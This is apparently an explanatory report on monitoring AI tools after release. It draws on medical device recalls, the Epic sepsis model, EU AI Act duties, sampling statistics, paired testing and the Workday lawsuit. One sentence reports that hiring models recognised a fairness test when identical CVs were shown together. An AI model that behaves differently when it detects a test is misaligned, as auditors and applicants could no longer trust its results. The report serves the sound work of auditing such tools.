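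Such an assistant would pass a paired test on the day of release, because the bias doesn't exist yet. To detect it, an assessor would have to run several simulations, each with many rounds of hiring from equally able groups. Wu and colleagues found that the groups didn't end up in the same places in every run, so averaging over runs or employers could hide the bias.

The most effective remedy in the game was a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired from the same village for the same type of job. Asking the model to be fair helped much less. A real employer could hardly use such a bonus for groups defined by race or sex. Clearing the assistant's memory, or keeping group membership out of that memory, would be safer.

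### Who could compare decisions across employers

The EU AI Act will require a separate assessment of each provider's hiring tool, but it doesn't require anyone to compare the decisions of different tools. New York's audits also examine one tool at a time. A vendor that sells the same tool to ten employers could treat repeated rejection of the same applicant as a foreseeable risk and test for it. But the wholesaler, which built its own tool, can't know which models other employers use.

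A specialist vendor is in the best position to check, because it may hold the same applicant's results from many employers. Pymetrics gave each applicant a unique ID, which made the measurement possible. The developer of a general model typically receives the CV and the prompt, but not the employer's cut-off or final decision, and its contracts may restrict what it can do with customers' data. The developer could still run one set of CVs through many plausible hiring prompts and count how many good candidates fail under all of them.

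Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standardised audits that show how far different firms' biases coincide. For example, a regulator might send every provider the same 500 CVs from candidates whom experienced recruiters consider qualified. If the tools' errors are independent, practically no CV will be rejected by all of them. Some CVs are harder to judge than others, but if every tool rejected the same 20, the regulator would have good reason to read them and look for a common cause. The audit requires no real applicants' data, although the regulator would have to replace the CVs regularly so that providers couldn't tune their tools to them.

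Existing powers are poorly suited to identifying applicants whom every algorithm rejects. Bommasani and colleagues point out that American agencies can investigate discrimination by race, sex or age, but many of these applicants will have no such characteristic in common. The workforce statistics that large employers file each year are also aggregated, so nobody can use them to follow one applicant from firm to firm. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records instead.

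Independent researchers can find adverse impact that a vendor's own analysis misses. Across all pymetrics positions combined, the selection rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for White applicants, well above the four-fifths threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

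Pymetrics had agreed that it could not edit or veto the research. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They therefore ask legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

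## Monitoring after release: medical devices, and what carries over to hiring, grading and credit

Medical devices already have some of the public records that researchers would like from hiring vendors. The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it clears, along with their recalls and fault reports from manufacturers and hospitals. Outsiders can therefore estimate how often checks before sale miss a fault and how long the fault takes to surface.

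Most of these devices are purpose-built. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that 78% of cleared AI devices are in radiology. A typical radiology product checks one kind of scan for one kind of finding, which makes it much easier to monitor than a language model whose prompt can be edited.

### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for 182 recalls in all. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. A recall doesn't always take a device out of use, because it can be a correction made on site.

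Nearly all the devices had reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The manufacturer doesn't have to test the device on patients first. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

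Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That percentage can mislead, because a few devices with many recalls weigh heavily in it, and a device cleared in 2023 could only have had an early recall by the time of the study. Per-device estimates avoid both problems and still show an early peak, with about 3.4% of devices recalled within one year and 8.2% within five.

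A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between missing evidence and recalls. Of the 903 devices in the study, manufacturers had recalled 43, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, devices with missing information about such studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect.

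The analysis also held constant the problems that users reported after release, which may hide part of a real effect. If poor validation leads to faults and faults lead to recalls, comparing only devices with the same reported faults leaves out much of the harm that poor validation does.

The clearest risk factor in the study was hardware. Devices that combined software with equipment had more than four times the recall rate of stand-alone software products, only 2.1% of which had a recall. Hiring tools are stand-alone software too, so the overall recall rate is a poor guide to how often they fail. The most common problem among recalled devices carries over better. It affected 12 of the 43 and concerned use, such as people operating the device in a way the manufacturer hadn't expected. The wholesaler's manager does the same by rewriting the prompt.

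Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the fault. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suspect that investors pressed these companies to launch quickly, but the companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to trace them. The recall count also leaves out faults that a manufacturer fixed in an ordinary software update, including updates made under a change plan agreed in advance.

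### Missing reports of harm

The FDA's database of adverse events, MAUDE, contains mandatory reports from manufacturers and voluntary reports from doctors and patients. Ren and colleagues combined it with safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no matching report in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled, so someone relying on these sources would have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices. The researchers searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports.

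Many existing reports contain too little information. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on AI devices and judged that about a quarter might involve the AI, but they couldn't tell for about a third. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports on roughly 950 devices and concluded that the reporting system isn't adequate for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective.

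Part of the reason is that a report depends on someone noticing a specific event, such as a nurse seeing a pump stop. If software that reads scans misses 12% of tumours at one hospital and 6% at another, no individual doctor sees a malfunction, because each missed tumour looks like the kind of error any reader makes. Discrimination by a hiring tool is hard to notice for the same reason, since each rejection looks ordinary.

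### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital discovered the best-known failure of this kind by comparing a model's warnings with its patients' outcomes. Epic, which sells software for hospital records, offered a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although it had no FDA clearance. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

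Epic's sepsis model gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. At the alert level the researchers tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model to their own patients before using it, and later revised the model. But if the model only works after tuning, evidence from the untuned product or from another hospital isn't enough, and each hospital needs its own test.

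This model was built for a single task. Testing it required its scores and the later diagnosis of every patient, including those for whom it raised no alarm, but did not require access to its code. Without the diagnoses of patients who had no alarm, nobody could have calculated that the model missed 67% of the cases.

### What the EU AI Act requires after release

The EU AI Act will also require monitoring of hiring, grading and credit tools, and it divides the work between provider and deployer. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that the system still complies. Where relevant, the monitoring must include interactions with other AI systems, which could cover CERRE's example of the hospital with four vendors.

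The provider bases this work on a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment replaced the template with guidance but kept the plan compulsory. Without a binding template, a provider has more freedom to choose what to measure and how often, much as it already chooses its own tests before release.

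Article 26(5) requires deployers, such as employers, to monitor the tool as its instructions describe and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If a deployer has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and notify the provider and the authorities. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

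Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination in hiring can count even if nobody is physically hurt. But a provider that never compares selection rates may never learn of the discrimination, and checking more carefully may give it more to report.

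The data are split among several parties. The employer has the CVs, the ratings and the final decisions. A separate vendor receives whatever its customers pass on. The authorities receive incident reports and can ask for more. Employers must tell applicants that they are using a high-risk tool on them, and applicants can ask for an explanation of their own case but can't see anyone else's. Providers register their tools in a public database but don't have to include performance figures, so researchers couldn't use it to repeat the studies of device recalls.

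The wholesaler is both provider and deployer, so it holds all the records it is allowed to keep, but it also has nobody outside the company to point out a problem.

### Outcomes that employers and lenders don't see

Even a complete set of the wholesaler's records would not show how rejected applicants would have performed as warehouse managers, because they never got the job. The sepsis alarm could be tested because patients develop sepsis whether or not it sounds, although early treatment can make some cases harder to identify.

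Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) used the term "selective labels problem" for cases where the decision being evaluated also determines which outcomes anyone observes. Suppose the wholesaler's tool forwards 600 of 2,000 applicants, and recruiters find 480 of them suitable. If the other 1,400 include 20 suitable people, the tool found 96% of the suitable applicants. If they include 400, it found 55%. The wholesaler's records would look the same in both cases.

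Lenders see defaults only among the applicants they approve. If the model wrongly refuses everyone who writes in a casual tone, the lender never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. Retraining on the approved loans won't correct the mistake and may entrench it.

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem for cases where several people make the decisions and some are more lenient than others. Suppose a bank randomly assigns applicants to two loan officers, one who approves 90 of every 100 and another who approves 60.

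1. Take the 90 applicants whom the lenient officer approved, whose repayments the bank can see.
2. Have the model reject the 30 it considers riskiest, which leaves 60.
3. Compare the defaults among those 60 with the defaults among the strict officer's 60.

If fewer of the model's 60 defaulted than of the strict officer's, the model is better at the same approval rate. The lender still learns nothing about the ten whom the lenient officer refused. Once a single model makes every decision, there is no lenient officer to compare it with, so the lender should run this test while people still decide.

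The problem mostly doesn't affect grading, because an examination board can have any essay marked again. But someone has to select a sample of essays to re-mark, and the error in Massachusetts was discovered only because a teacher complained.

### How many applicants it takes to see a gap

An employer can still compare selection rates between groups, since that requires no knowledge of how the rejected applicants would have performed. The difficulty is the number of applicants. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

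n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the selection rate and d is the gap to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With a selection rate of 30%, 2p(1 − p) is 0.42.

| Gap in selection rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 12 points | about 230 |
| 3 points | about 3,660 |

The largest gap Karvonen and Marks found after adding a company's details was about 12 points, while Llama 3.1 8B showed a gap of 3 points in the test of fourteen models. Detecting a gap a quarter the size takes 16 times as many people, because the number needed is proportional to 1/d², where d is the gap.

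Suppose 10% of the wholesaler's 2,000 monthly applicants belong to an ethnic minority. The larger group partly makes up for the small size of the minority group, so detecting a 3-point difference would take about 2,030 minority applicants, instead of the 3,660 needed if the groups were equal in size. At 200 a month, that would take ten months. If half of all applicants don't state their ethnicity, it would take 20 months, and the result would be reliable only if those who answer resemble those who don't. Missing ethnicity data is also common in New York's audits.

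By that time the supplier may have replaced the model, and the figures would combine results from two systems. The records may also have been deleted, because the Act only requires deployers to keep the automatic logs for six months, and data protection law discourages keeping applicants' details longer than necessary. Six months of records would cover at most 1,200 of the wholesaler's minority applicants, too few to detect a gap of 3 points.

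Checking more often increases the risk of false alarms. If the tool is fair and the wholesaler tests each month's applicants separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. The wholesaler could set a stricter threshold for each month, but would then need even more applicants to detect a real gap. A vendor with hundreds of customers could pool their data and detect a 3-point gap within weeks, though pooling can hide a problem at a single employer.

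### Checks on live decisions

Reviewing a random sample of rejections helps fill in the missing outcomes. Suppose recruiters read 100 of the 1,400 CVs that the tool rejects each month, mixed with forwarded CVs so that they can't tell which is which. If they consider three of the 100 suitable, the best estimate is 42 wrongly rejected applicants a month, but the true number could be from about 10 to 120. After six months at the same rate, the range narrows to about 25 to 65. At three minutes per CV, reading the sample takes five hours a month, and the three people found can still get an interview.

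Such a review measures what recruiters think of a CV. Interviewing a random few of the rejected applicants would give better evidence, and hiring some of them would give better evidence still, though few employers would agree to that. Lenders can run a similar experiment by approving a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off. If a lender makes 500 such loans of €1,000 each, 15% of them default, and 60% of each defaulted loan is lost, the lender loses €45,000 before counting interest from the borrowers who repay. But a borrower who can't repay is worse off than one who was refused, and EU consumer credit rules only allow a loan if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. The experiment is therefore limited to borderline applicants whom a second assessment finds likely to repay.

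In shadow testing, a system processes real cases without affecting any of them. The wholesaler could let its recruiters judge all 2,000 CVs for a month while the tool rates the same CVs in the background. Suppose the recruiters interview 600 people, the tool would have rejected 200 of those, and 120 of the 200 do well. The wholesaler then knows the tool would have lost at least 120 good applicants, a figure it could not get from the tool's own decisions. Shadow testing is most informative before people hand over the decisions. Afterwards, the wholesaler can keep some of this benefit by leaving a few randomly chosen vacancies to recruiters alone.

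Live paired tests are the easiest way to watch for discrimination. The employer sends invented CVs through the working system at regular intervals, each under two names, and removes them before they reach a recruiter. The CVs in each pair are identical apart from the name, so differences in experience don't add noise. If the name changes the decision in 8% of pairs, about 700 pairs are enough to detect a net gap of 3 points with the same risks of error as above. The wholesaler could run those 1,400 requests in an evening instead of waiting ten months for applicants, and repeat them whenever the supplier or a manager changes something.

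Testers should submit the two CVs in a pair separately, because the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested recognised a fairness test only when identical applications appeared side by side. They must also run both CVs with the current prompt, company text and surrounding software.

Regulators and researchers could use the same method without data from the vendor by sending fictitious applications to employers, as economists have long done to study human recruiters. They would see only the employer's final answer, and the applications would take up some recruiters' time.

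### Mobley v. Workday

If nobody inside a company looks for failures, or nobody reports them, they may come to light only in court. In the leading American case, Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. Many large employers use Workday's software to manage applications. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the system without success and that some rejections came within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). His CV lists Morehouse College, which Karvonen and Marks used as a signal of race in their test without names. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications and its customers make the decisions.

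Personal experience is weak evidence of bias at this scale. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one person in 2,600 would fail 100 times in a row by luck alone, which is a lot of people among millions of applicants. Telling bad luck from a biased tool requires selection rates by group and the tool's scores.

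The case has produced some information about the tools. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes Candidate Skills Match, a Workday feature that compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. The order doesn't describe it as a general language model. Workday acknowledged that it can see which customers have switched on AI features and, if a customer consents, what score an applicant received. It also stated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue.

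In that order, dated 16 May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed provisionally on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. It excluded people whom the software had filtered only by criteria the employer chose, because Workday would then be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet. This distinction will be hard to apply to a prompted language model, because the employer may write a criterion as vague as "we need people who fit in quickly" and leave the model's output to determine which applicants meet it.

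The suit has not yet produced selection rates by age. Workday argued in 2025 that its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' data and that it couldn't determine their ages even if it could look. The court replied that the contracts make an exception for court orders and that graduation year could stand in for age. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court has since refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers. A European vendor with similar contracts would struggle to do the monitoring that Article 72 calls for.

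More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group and to refuse a wider class action that could include millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, that each customer configures the features for itself, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they obtained don't include it.

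Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications fail everywhere, and people who joined a lawsuit over rejections would report mostly rejections from both groups even if the feature made things worse. Comparing employers with and without the feature is still a good idea, but it would require the rates at which older and younger applicants advanced at each employer, ideally before and after the feature was switched on. Hundreds of millions of applications a year would provide plenty of cases.

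The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued, and it hasn't yet considered whether the tools discriminate. Some of that time went on legal questions that later cases may not have to reargue. In July 2026, for example, the judge refused Workday an early appeal against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the judge has also accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of unreasonable delay, which they dispute.

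For comparison, the median AI device recall in the study by Ren and colleagues came after 15 months. A vendor might replace its language model several times in four years, and a court-ordered test would then examine a different system unless somebody had kept the old versions and logs.

A newer suit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, was filed in California in January 2026. It alleges that Eightfold's tools produce profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure, which raises questions under consumer-reporting law, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). That law lets people see the reports that companies such as credit bureaus compile about them, and dispute errors. If courts apply it to hiring scores, rejected applicants could find out that a tool had scored them and correct errors such as a misread certificate, without first proving discrimination.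 They would still see only their own scores, so someone would have to collect scores from many applicants to find a pattern.
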